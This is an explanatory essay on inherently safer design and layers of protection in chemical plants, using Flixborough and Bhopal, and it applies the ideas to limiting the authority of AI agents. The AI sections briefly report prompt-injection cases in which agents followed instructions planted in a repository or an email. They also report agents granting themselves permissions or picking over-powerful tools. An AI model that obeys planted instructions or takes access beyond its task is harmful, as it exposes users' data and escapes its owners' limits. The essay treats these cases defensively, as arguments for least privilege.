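# Inherently safer design and layers of protection in chemical plants, and what carries over to AI components

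## Hazards, safeguards and the order in which engineers prefer them

Inherently safer design means removing a danger from a plant, or shrinking it, before adding any equipment to control it. Layers of protection are the controls, alarms, shutdown devices, walls and emergency crews that stand between people and whatever danger remains. Chemical engineers developed the two ideas in the decades after a run of large fires and explosions in the 1970s, and now treat them as parts of one job. Both ideas depend on the distinction between a hazard and a risk, which ordinary speech tends to blur.

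A hazard is a material, condition or power that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. Petrol is a hazard because it burns, and it remains one inside a sealed tank that never leaks. Hendershot (2004) explains in *Inherently Safer Design* that eliminating a hazard requires changing the material or the conditions of its use. Risk, by contrast, combines how often harm is likely to happen with how bad it would be.

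A more hazardous option can carry less risk. In a training course for chemical engineers, Sandia National Laboratories (2012), an American government laboratory, compared crossing a country by land with crossing it by commercial airliner. The airliner carries its passengers at 970 km/h, 10.3 km above the ground, beside tanks full of fuel, so its hazards far exceed those of a car. Flying is still safer per mile, because airlines protect against those hazards with safeguards that very rarely fail together. In the course's plant example, replacing one large gas cylinder with many small ones reduces the hazard, since no single leak can release as much. But workers then connect and disconnect cylinders far more often, and gas can escape at each connection. Whether the risk goes up or down depends on how much smaller the leaks are and how much more often they happen.

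### Flixborough, 1974

Nypro (UK) made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6, at a works near the English village of Flixborough. One step blew air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much as petrol does, in six reactors set at descending heights so that the liquid flowed from each to the next by gravity. The reactors worked at 155°C and nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. That temperature is about 75°C above cyclohexane's boiling point at atmospheric pressure, so only the pressure kept it liquid, and any large opening would turn much of it into vapour at once. The process also needed a large amount of cyclohexane, because little of it reacted on each pass. About 94% of the fluid leaving the last reactor was still cyclohexane, which the plant separated out and recycled.

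On 27 March 1974 workers found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5, and the next morning a manager found a crack about six feet long in its shell. At a meeting that day, staff decided to remove the reactor and connect Reactor 4 directly to Reactor 6. The openings were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches, and the pipe needed a bend because the two reactors stood at different heights. Fitters welded it from three lengths, with only a chalk drawing on the workshop floor as a plan. They bolted it between two expansion bellows, the flexible metal sleeves that let pipework expand and contract with heat, and supported it with scaffold poles.

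*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the court of inquiry, found that nobody at Nypro had calculated the forces on the new assembly. The internal pressure pushed on each end with a force of about 38 tonnes, which tended to twist the bellows and fold the pipe because the pipe had a bend in it. Staff tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the pressure could reach 11 kg/cm² before the plant's safety valves opened. The pipe held for two months before it failed.

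The bypass pipe gave way on Saturday 1 June, while the plant was starting up after another repair, and left two 28-inch holes. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014) gives the release as 40 tons of cyclohexane. *Flixborough 50 Years On* (Turney) gives only 10 to 15 tonnes, so the 40 tons that most accounts repeat is uncertain. Either amount was enough to cause the explosion, which happened when the vapour met a flame or a hot surface within a minute or so. The court estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 15 to 45 tons of TNT. It killed 28 people, injured 36 more on the site and damaged some 1,800 houses.

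Whether people survived depended a great deal on where they were. All eighteen people in the control room died, and the other ten dead were operators elsewhere on the works. Following the practice of the time, the designers had put the control room closer to the reactors than any other occupied building. Turney's conference paper *Flixborough* describes its brick walls and the heavy concrete floor above the operators' heads. The explosion also destroyed the laboratory, though everyone inside got out, and the main office block, which was empty because it was a Saturday. The court cautioned that operators behind blast walls might have survived the explosion and then died in the fires.

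### "What you don't have, can't leak"

The court blamed the pipe. It called the original plant well designed, found nothing in it that created an unacceptable risk, and recommended that companies design and test every modification to the standard of the original plant. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, took the accident as a reason to look at the plant itself. In 1977 he gave a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published the following year. According to CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, he asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable and toxic material, whether something less hazardous would work, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. Edwards writes that until then the industry had responded to hazards with better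 procedures, more safety devices and better emergency response.

A smaller inventory (the quantity of hazardous material present at one time) makes every possible break in a pipe less harmful, including those that nobody has thought of, whereas preventing a break requires knowing what would cause it. Fifty years after the Flixborough explosion, engineers still disagree about what broke the temporary pipe, but keeping less cyclohexane behind it would have reduced the harm whatever the cause. The company's technical adviser argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe had burst first and set off a small explosion, which brought down the temporary one. The court rejected this as a chain of improbabilities. An industrial chemist, Ralph King, later proposed that water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane and flashed into steam, and laboratory work in 2000 showed that such mixing could raise the pressure by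 almost 4 bar. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, still allows that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have come first.

Kletz thought that good design and operation could keep plants with large inventories under control, and he did not propose banning them. He objected that designers had accepted whatever quantity the process called for without consciously considering it, and he asked them to make a low inventory one of their aims. The Department of Employment's court had come close to the same view, remarking that money spent on making the original plant safer might often bring a better return than elaborate safety systems. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd accept that the bad engineering of the pipe was the principal cause of the accident, but add that the consequences would have been much less severe with less cyclohexane,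 with cyclohexane below its boiling point, or with a control room further away. These judgements are compatible because the pipe affected how likely the accident was, while the cyclohexane affected its size.

Kletz first called his approach "intrinsically safer". He changed the adjective to "inherently" because "intrinsically safe" already described a class of electrical equipment. The approach now comes down to four principles, some of which also go by older names:

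| Principle | Earlier name | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize | Intensification | Keeps a smaller quantity of the hazardous material |
| Substitute | Substitution | Chooses a less hazardous material or reaction |
| Moderate | Attenuation | Uses the material in a milder form or under milder conditions |
| Simplify | Error tolerance | Removes needless complexity, so that mistakes are rarer and do less damage |

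### Four ways to treat one hazard

Few plants can remove every hazard. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns, so a refinery cannot remove that hazard. Engineers sort their measures against the remaining hazards into four kinds. Hendershot illustrates all four with a rotary lawn mower, whose hazard is a sharp, fast-spinning blade.

Hendershot illustrates the kinds of safeguard with a lawn mower. An inherent measure eliminates the blade, for example by using a string trimmer, which cuts grass with a whirling cord. Hendershot also suggests sheep, but concedes that they bring problems of their own. A passive measure keeps the blade but adds a barrier, such as the mower's steel deck, which keeps hands and feet out. An active measure detects something and responds to it, as the "dead man" switch on the handle does when it disengages the blade as soon as the operator lets go. Procedural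 measures rely on what people do, so the operator is trained to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

These safeguards differ in how much has to go right for them to work. With the trimmer, nothing does, because there is no blade to touch. The deck has to be in place and intact, which anyone can check by looking. The switch works only if nobody has taped the lever down and, at the moment the operator slips, the lever springs back, the linkage moves and the blade disengages. The shoes protect only a person who knows the rule, owns the shoes and still puts them on for the hundredth lawn.

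Suppose that an automatic shutdown consists of a sensor, a computer and a valve, each of which works 99 times in 100, and that they fail independently. (These figures are invented.) The shutdown needs all three, so it works with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97, and fails nearly three times as often as any one part.

Flixborough had a safeguard of this sort. Two instruments measured the oxygen in the gas leaving the reactors, and if it passed 4% they shut off the air supply and flooded the system with nitrogen. Anyone in the control room could cancel the flooding by setting a timer behind the instrument panel to zero. A hazard that is absent needs no safeguard that someone could cancel. CEP describes an inherent feature as so fundamental that nobody can defeat it "without changing the process".

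Hendershot writes that the categories, from most to least reliable, are "usually (but not always)" inherent, passive, active and procedural. The categories also overlap. Engineers disagree, for example, about whether a reactor strong enough to contain its own worst runaway reaction counts as inherent or passive, though according to CEP the label does not matter if the design is suitable. A firmer reason to start with inherent safety is that safeguards can themselves cause harm. First-generation car air bags, an active safeguard, killed or seriously injured some children and small adults in collisions they would probably have survived with little or no injury. Manufacturers then made the bags less energetic, which is an inherently safer design.

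### The picture of nested layers

Plants use all four kinds of measure at once, and engineers usually draw them as rings around the process, like the layers of an onion. The process design is at the center, with whatever hazard the designers could not remove. The next ring is the control system, the instruments and computers that run the plant in normal operation, followed by the alarms and the operators who respond to them. The safety instrumented system is next, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the process down when a reading passes a limit. Relief valves, which let out excess pressure, come after that, followed by passive barriers such as dikes, which hold spills, and blast walls. The outermost rings are the emergency response on the site and in the surrounding community.

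The drawing can mislead because it makes every ring look as though it guards against every accident. At Flixborough a control valve regulated the pressure, operators could vent gas by hand if it rose, and safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm². All three protected the plant against too much pressure, but according to the court's findings the pipe broke at a pressure that careful operators could be expected to allow. None of them guarded against a pipe that was too weak. The outer rings did not include a blast wall. The company's safety manager was preparing a disaster plan, but he had designed it for an emergency that grows by stages, and the court judged that it would have made no difference. Engineers therefore start any calculation with layers by asking whether each ring could stop one particular accident by itself.

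### Authority as a hazard

An AI component is a program that is built on a machine-learned model and acts without a person approving each action. Where a chemical plant might have an inventory of cyclohexane, an AI component has authority, which is everything it is technically able to change, such as data, money, accounts, equipment or other programs.

A company might let such a program pay its suppliers. The program reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them with the company's orders and sends the payments through the company's bank login. It is instructed to pay correct invoices and nothing else, but its authority depends on the login. If the login can send any sum to any account, the program has the authority to send the company's entire balance to anyone. If the login also opens the supplier records, the program has the authority to change the bank details of every supplier on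 file.

The program may never do any of this. It may pay every invoice correctly for years, much as the temporary pipe held for two months. A good record is evidence about the risk, but it does not make the hazard any smaller.

Kletz's question applies to AI components almost unchanged: does the program need that much authority to do its work? It is less clear how far his answers apply. Cyclohexane has a weight and a boiling point, and it has to cross the ground between the reactors and the control room. A bank login has no such physical limits, and a program can reuse it a second later. Some of the chemical engineers' methods may work only because a chemical is a finite amount of material in a particular place, and it is uncertain which of them can also limit what an AI component can affect.

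## Keeping less of a hazard, or replacing it

A tank that holds one tonne of petrol can spill at most one tonne, whatever equipment fails or whoever makes a mistake, provided nothing refills it during the leak. Designers therefore also count what the pumps and connecting pipes could add before somebody shuts them off. Minimizing, the first of Kletz's principles, relies on this limit. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz describes the aim as using "so little that it hardly matters if it all leaks out".

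### How far a smaller explosion reaches

With explosions, the harm shrinks more slowly than the inventory. A blast spreads in all directions, and the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, so eight times as much explosive produces a given pressure only twice as far away. Engineers write this as

R = k × M^(1/3)

where M is the mass of explosive, R is the distance at which the blast has weakened to some chosen pressure (the pressure that breaks windows, for example), and k is a constant that goes with that pressure. If the mass falls tenfold, the distance falls by the cube root of ten, which is about 2.2. The ground inside that distance is a circle, so its area falls by the square of that number, about 4.6. Suppose ten tonnes would damage houses up to 300 metres away. One tonne would damage them up to about 140 metres away, and the area at risk would fall from 28 hectares to 6.

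Halving the mass shortens the distance by only a fifth, so small cuts have a limited effect. The rule is also less accurate for vapour clouds than for compact charges, because the clouds spread across a site before they ignite, as happened at Flixborough. It gives only a rough estimate close to such a cloud.

Makers of nitroglycerine, the liquid explosive in dynamite, cut the amount in the reactor about a thousandfold. For decades they made it in stirred batches of about a tonne. The reaction gives off heat, and a batch that grew too hot could explode, so an operator had to watch the thermometer. By a well-known account, he sat on a one-legged stool so that he would fall off if he dozed. Chemical engineers later realised that slow mixing was limiting a fast reaction. A small vessel with very fast stirring and a continuous flow of ingredients could match the big one's output while holding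 about a kilogram. These are the figures usually quoted, and they are best read as orders of magnitude. By the cube-root rule, a thousandfold cut reduces the reach of an explosion to a tenth and the affected area to a hundredth.

Kletz thought reactors offered more scope for reducing the amount of hazardous material than any other part of a plant, because many reactions are slow and so require a large quantity of material in the vessel. Better mixing can often reduce that quantity. Where it cannot, he suggested replacing the pot with a long thin tube. In theory, a pipe 5 cm across can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If it breaks, its width limits the rate of the leak, and closing a valve stops it.

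Smaller inventories also need smaller and cheaper equipment, and Kletz credits much of the progress to companies that wanted to save money. But companies do not always take the saving. Higee, a compact rotating machine that replaces tall distillation columns, could halve equipment costs, yet very few were in use even at the company that invented it. Operating managers doubted that rotating machinery would be reliable. Distillation equipment was also a small part of a project's total cost, so the people in charge saw little reason to risk a delay for the saving.

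### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide works in Bhopal, India, released most of its contents into the air. It had held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that boils at 39°C. Water had got into the tank and reacted with the liquid, and the heat drove the vapour out through the vent. Thousands of people in the surrounding neighbourhoods died. In *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, Ellis ranks it as the deadliest accident in the process industry.

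The works had safeguards against this accident, but months earlier managers had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep the tank cold. The scrubber, meant to neutralise escaping vapour, was on standby that night and was not designed for such a large flow. The flare was meant to burn whatever got past the scrubber, but workers had removed a corroded section of its pipe and not yet replaced it.

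Better maintenance would have helped, but Ellis points out that plants all over the world had the same kind of tank and protection, and that their owners had accepted the large inventory because they judged a release unlikely enough. He adds that people who rely on many layers can grow complacent and let the controls decay over the years.

Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, made in one step at the works and used up in a later one. A stock of it lets the later step keep running while the earlier one is down for repair. Kletz counts it among the many materials that are "convenient but not essential to store". A plant that uses methyl isocyanate as fast as it makes it needs to hold little more than what is in the connecting pipe. After the accident many companies cut their stocks drastically, and Union Carbide set out to reduce or eliminate such storage at all its similar plants. Ellis asks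 why the industry had not done so earlier.

### Replacing the material or the reaction

Chemists can also make carbaryl, the insecticide produced at Bhopal, without methyl isocyanate. Union Carbide combined two of the three ingredients first, which produced methyl isocyanate, and then added the third. Combining the same ingredients in a different order gives the same insecticide through a less dangerous intermediate. Phosgene, one of the ingredients, is a poisonous gas that both routes need, so the change removes one hazard and leaves another.

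Many waterworks disinfect water with chlorine, which arrives as a liquid under pressure. If a container breaks, it releases a poisonous cloud that drifts with the wind. Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach, is also a disinfectant, but it comes dissolved in water, so most of a spill stays on the floor. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) lists replacing chlorine with sodium hypochlorite as an example of substitution.

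Some of Kletz's examples replace a material that is dangerous if misused with one that is hard to misuse. Waterworks that need to make water less alkaline can add carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Any excess carbon dioxide does not dissolve, so nobody can overdose the supply. Other examples change the reaction. Burning toxic waste can easily get out of control and produce harmful by-products, but an electrochemical process can break the waste down at 70 to 96°C instead.

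A safer substitute often does the job less well. One way to purify helium is to pass it over a bed of carbon at -196°C. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel is a less efficient substitute for the carbon, but it cannot burn.

### When the risk moves somewhere else

The main objection to both principles is that a plant can reduce its own risk by shifting it to other people. The bleach that replaces chlorine at a waterworks comes from a factory that uses chlorine to make it. AIChE warns that the switch may increase the amount of chlorine at that factory, and that the question is whether it reduces the total risk or only moves it.

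Keeping a smaller stock has a similar drawback, because the plant needs more deliveries. In Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* (2007), Hendershot describes a plant that shrinks its storage tank and therefore has to switch from rail cars of about 300,000 pounds to trucks of about 30,000, which means ten times as many shipments. If the cargo is explosive, the cube-root rule implies that each truck threatens an area 4.6 times smaller than a rail car does, but ten trucks replace each rail car. If each journey is equally likely to end in an explosion, the expected area damaged per year is about 2.2 times larger than before, so splitting a hazard into small parcels is a much weaker safety measure than having less of it.

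Which option is safer can also depend on who is at risk. Hendershot considers a plant that can buy chlorine in one 90-ton rail car or in ninety 1-ton cylinders. Neighbours several miles away should prefer the cylinders, since a leak from one probably wouldn't reach them. The operators should prefer the rail car, since they would have to connect it only once instead of connecting ninety cylinders.

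The usual reply is that designers should compare options over the whole life of a process, from the first laboratory work to the final shutdown, and count every hazard that an option adds as well as those it removes. Hendershot doubts that any technology will ever be inherently safer in every respect. Refrigerants show how such a comparison works and how it can miss hazards that nobody knows about yet. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic, or light hydrocarbons, which burn. In the 1930s manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they have low acute toxicity and do not burn. Decades later scientists found that CFCs damage the environment, and countries phased many of them out.

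Several kilograms of leaked hydrocarbon could make the air in a kitchen explosive, so when some manufacturers went back to hydrocarbons, they redesigned the whole appliance to work with as little as a couple of hundred grams. Keeping less of the substance made up for the danger introduced by replacing the old one.

### Giving an AI component less authority

For an AI component, minimizing means giving it less authority. Computer security has an established rule for this, the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires.

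The authority to spend money is the simplest kind to reduce. Suppose the company with the invoice-paying program keeps £2 million in the bank and pays £50,000 of invoices a week. Staff could open a second account, put £50,000 into it every Monday, and give the program a login that reaches only that account. The most the company could lose in a week to a misread invoice, a forged one or a stolen login would then fall from £2 million to £50,000. The possible loss falls in proportion to the balance, so the cube-root rule does not carry over.

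Access to data is harder to limit to what a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in collections called repositories. A common type of access token (a string of characters that works like a password) lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository. An attacker who planted an instruction in a public repository reportedly got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token for reading the one repository would have prevented this, but people rarely issue such a token because the user's next request may be to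 fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the request after that may concern a different repository.

### How much unused access agents hold

Researchers have only partly measured the access that AI agents have, and some of the largest counts cover people. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million users of business software, and reports that employees used 4% of them over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* presents the same study but reports that in most applications, 4% of workers did anything at all, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. If both of Cyera's figures held everywhere, less than 1% of permissions would be in use. By either account, most of the access was unused, which matters for AI because companies often let an agent act through an employee's account.

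Other studies have covered the tools that people attach to agents. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, did more than their task required. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,562 applications for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. The MCP counts don't establish how much of that access the applications needed for their tasks.

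Surveys suggest that companies give AI agents more access than they realize. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports a study by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates in which only a third of agents had least-privilege access, though 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. Cequence sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Without that distinction, a company cannot tell which of an agent's permissions go unused.

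Agents do not reliably pick a weaker tool when it would be enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents on tasks they could do with either a less powerful or a more powerful tool. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

### Permissions that expire

Authority also accumulates over time, much as a plant accumulates stock. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the permissions an agent holds but does not need at each step of a task, then adding up the counts. Suppose a task reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. An agent that holds all three from the start has two spare permissions at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps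 it, it has 0, 1 and 2 spare, for a total of 3. If each permission instead expires at the end of its step, the total is 0.

Yu and colleagues built 12 simulated workflows and found averages of 26, 13 and 0 for these three arrangements, compared with 117 for an agent with every permission in its field. They also tested a small language model on a simulated mail task in which a delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model sent it in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The zeros partly result from the design, because the researchers specified in advance what each step needed. A real system would have to work that out, and could remove a permission the agent still needed.

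Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that each agent should have its own identity with a specific scope, instead of borrowing a person's. They also build on the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities within one session: taking in untrusted material, accessing sensitive data, and sending data out or changing things.

Their own proposal puts a price on authority. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, for a limited time, from a budget. Their example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price then rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by the multiplier

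s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already contains. With one of the three elements present, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3. The third would make it infinite, so the system refuses the request. The agent sees these prices while it plans, and can give back what it no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and how well it would work in practice is still unknown.

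### A model without the dangerous knowledge

A developer can also reduce what a model is able to do. A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it is trained on an enormous collection of text. Developers usually then train it to refuse dangerous requests. This later training resembles safety equipment added to a hazardous plant, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Anyone who can download the model can train it further, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo the existing protections.

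O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Their test case was biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they measured the model's knowledge of it with an established set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a safe proxy. Before pretraining, a filter flagged every document containing two or more terms from a list. The strict version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main collection. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents meant for the last phase of training and let some back in. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training.

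The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. The effect of filtering also survived further training on harmless text, which quickly undid the main alternative safeguard.

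The filtered models still answered well when given a passage that contained the missing knowledge. An agent with a search tool can find such passages itself, so filtering its model is like emptying a tank but leaving the supply pipe attached. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, helped with this, but no combination held against every test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer among several.

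Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. Two earlier groups filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on facts than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may pick it up from almost any text.

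The 6.9-billion-parameter models were small and well behind the leading ones of their size, so it was unclear whether filtering would still work at a larger scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The study removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less computing. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. The largest filtered model answered medical exam questions at about the level of chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. These models are still far smaller than commercial ones.

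The weak point of filtering training data is deciding what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but it removed over 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering, but according to O'Brien and colleagues none had given precise details of what they removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

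This method doesn't work for some abilities because they are what customers pay for. A coding assistant has to be able to write programs, including harmful ones, much as petrol has to burn.

### Fixed code in place of a general model

Substitution has a counterpart too, since in many tasks an ordinary program with fixed rules, or a small model whose reasoning people can follow, can replace a general language model. The invoice program could use a model only to read the amount and the supplier's name from each email. Fixed code would then compare them with the company's order and pay only the bank account already on file. A forged invoice could still fool the model, but the model would have no access to the bank, and the worst result would be a wrong payment to a genuine supplier, no larger than the value of an order.

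The idea of carrying inherent safety over to machine learning goes back at least to Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He took four strategies from engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves (a margin of extra strength), safe failure and procedural safeguards. He illustrated inherently safe design with an airship that carries no hydrogen. For machine learning, he proposed either insisting on models that people can interpret or leaving out any input that does not cause the outcome. Both aim to stop a model from relying on accidental patterns in its training data, which may disappear once it is in use. He accepted that such models may score lower on standard tests of accuracy, a drawback much like that of silica gel.

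Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) wrote in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining an opaque model after the fact does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model applies. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) adopted the four strategies for self-driving cars in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*. They judged inherently safe AI to be a long way off and concentrated on safe failure and safety margins.

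The hazard Varshney wanted to remove was uncertainty about how a model will behave on unfamiliar cases, not the model's authority. An interpretable model does reduce that uncertainty, which makes a mistake less likely. But if the model still holds a login to the company's whole bank balance, it has as much authority as before, and the worst consequence of a mistake is the same.

### Why permissions are harder to keep small

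Permissions accumulate more easily than chemicals. Somebody has to order a chemical and pump it in, and a larger stock needs a larger tank, which is expensive and easy to see, whereas granting a permission takes a click. Narrow permissions also mean more requests to approve, just as small cylinders mean more connections, and people get used to saying yes. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Agents can also grant permissions themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied agents that operate a phone's screen and found that they accept permission pop-ups to finish a task, though models differed widely. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes tools that request more access with each new feature and keep it after developers retire the feature. The £50,000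 account would fail in the same way if the company let the program request its own top-ups, because the limit would then apply to each top-up and not to the week.

A leak reduces what remains in a tank, but copying a login or a customer list leaves the original in place, and nobody may notice. Revoking a program's permission also does not erase the data it has already read. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count a session's history against it. Once an agent has read sensitive data, the session stays marked until the owner clears the agent's memory, even if the permission to read expired long before.

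Chemicals that are harmless apart can also be dangerous together. Bleach and acid, for example, release chlorine gas when mixed. A plant can store them in separate buildings, but an agent can combine its permissions as soon as it holds them. *MCP-38* points out that an attacker who controls an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools, so reviewing each tool separately can miss the danger.

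A separate program outside the agent's control can supply some of the missing physical limits by issuing short-lived credentials and refusing forbidden combinations of access. Nobody has to remember to remove a credential that expires, which makes it somewhat like a tank that drains itself every hour. However, the program can fail, so this is an active safeguard. Access is absent in Kletz's sense only if the agent has no way of obtaining it. Parkinson and colleagues also assume that the program has a record of every credential within the agent's reach. Their scheme does not cover a password left in a configuration file, which the agent could use for as long as it remains valid.

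## Milder conditions and simpler designs

Plants that can't replace a dangerous material or manage with much less of it can often keep it in a milder form, which engineers call moderation. In *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, Mansfield and Cassidy mention dissolving the material in a safe solvent and storing it at low pressure or low temperature. Alfred Nobel did something similar in 1867 when he made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert powder, which made it safer to handle. AIChE counts this as an early inherently safer design.

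### Cold chlorine and pressurized chlorine

Chlorine boils at -34°C under ordinary air pressure, so a plant that stores it as a liquid has to either keep it under pressure at the temperature of its surroundings or cool it to about -34°C, where it needs no extra pressure.

Chlorine in a pressure vessel at 25°C is 59 degrees hotter than its boiling point in the open air. If the vessel breaks, that extra heat turns part of the liquid into vapour at once. The fraction is

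f = c × ΔT / L

where ΔT is the number of degrees above the boiling point, c is the heat that warms a kilogram by one degree (about 0.95 kJ for liquid chlorine) and L is the heat that evaporates a kilogram (about 288 kJ). The result is about a fifth. The other four fifths mostly do not fall to the ground, because the sudden boiling breaks the liquid into a mist. Kaiser, Price and Urdaneta (1999), in *Technical Background Document for Offsite Consequence Analysis*, assume that the droplets are fine enough to stay in the air unless something blocks their path. In effect, the whole contents of the vessel become a cloud.

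Refrigerated chlorine has no extra heat to vaporize it, so it spills as a cold pool, and each kilogram must absorb 288 kJ from the ground and air to evaporate. A dike around the tank keeps the pool from spreading, which leaves less surface for heat to enter.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2009) publishes a method for estimating how far a gas cloud travels before it thins to a set limit, which for chlorine is 3 parts per million. For a gas stored under pressure, EPA assumes that everything escapes in ten minutes, so a vessel holding 50,000 pounds of chlorine (about 23 tonnes) would release 5,000 pounds a minute. For the same amount in a refrigerated tank inside a 275-square-foot dike, EPA calculates 73 pounds a minute, so the pool would take more than eleven hours to evaporate. The distances below assume a light wind and stable air, in which a cloud thins slowly.

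| 50,000 pounds of chlorine | Release per minute | Distance in open country | Distance in a built-up area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 5,000 pounds | 14 miles | 7 miles |
| Refrigerated, inside a dike | 73 pounds | 1.8 miles | 0.8 miles |

The release rate falls nearly seventyfold, but the distance falls only about eightfold because, in EPA's figures, it grows roughly as the square root of the rate. The 14-mile figure is rough. EPA warns that distances beyond six to ten miles are very uncertain, and Kaiser and colleagues found that predictions for one accident can differ by a factor of ten.

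Much of the benefit depends on the dike. Without it, the method assumes that the chlorine spreads into a pool one centimetre deep, covering more than fifty times the area inside the dike. A pool that thin would evaporate within about ten minutes, so EPA treats the spill as though the chlorine had been stored under pressure.

The material matters too. Ammonia is much less poisonous than chlorine, and its limit is 200 parts per million. EPA's lightest requirements apply only to processes whose worst accident would not reach the public. According to EPA, refrigerated ammonia inside a dike has a good chance of qualifying, even at many times the quantity that brings a plant under the rules, whereas refrigerated chlorine is unlikely to qualify.

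### Milder states that last

Refrigeration keeps a chemical in a milder state only while the cooling equipment runs. At Bhopal, managers had shut down the refrigeration system months before the accident. If cooling stops, a large insulated tank warms slowly, which gives operators time to respond. Even so, most ammonia shipped by sea is fully refrigerated, according to *Hazards and Risks of Ammonia and Ammonia Solutions* (Roosendans, 2023).

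A diluted chemical stays diluted without any equipment. Hydrochloric acid is hydrogen chloride, a poisonous gas, dissolved in water. A tank holding 50,000 pounds of 37% acid contains 18,500 pounds of hydrogen chloride. If a plant stored that much as a gas, EPA's method would give a release of 1,850 pounds a minute. Cool acid spilled on open ground would release about 250 pounds a minute, or 107 inside a 9,000-square-foot dike. Unlike refrigeration, dilution reduces the release even without a dike.

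Heat can undo the benefit of dilution. If the same acid is in a hot process and the plant has no better data, EPA's method assumes that all the hydrogen chloride escapes in ten minutes, the same assumption it makes for a gas. Dilution also requires larger tanks and more deliveries, because the acid weighs 2.7 times as much as the hydrogen chloride it contains.

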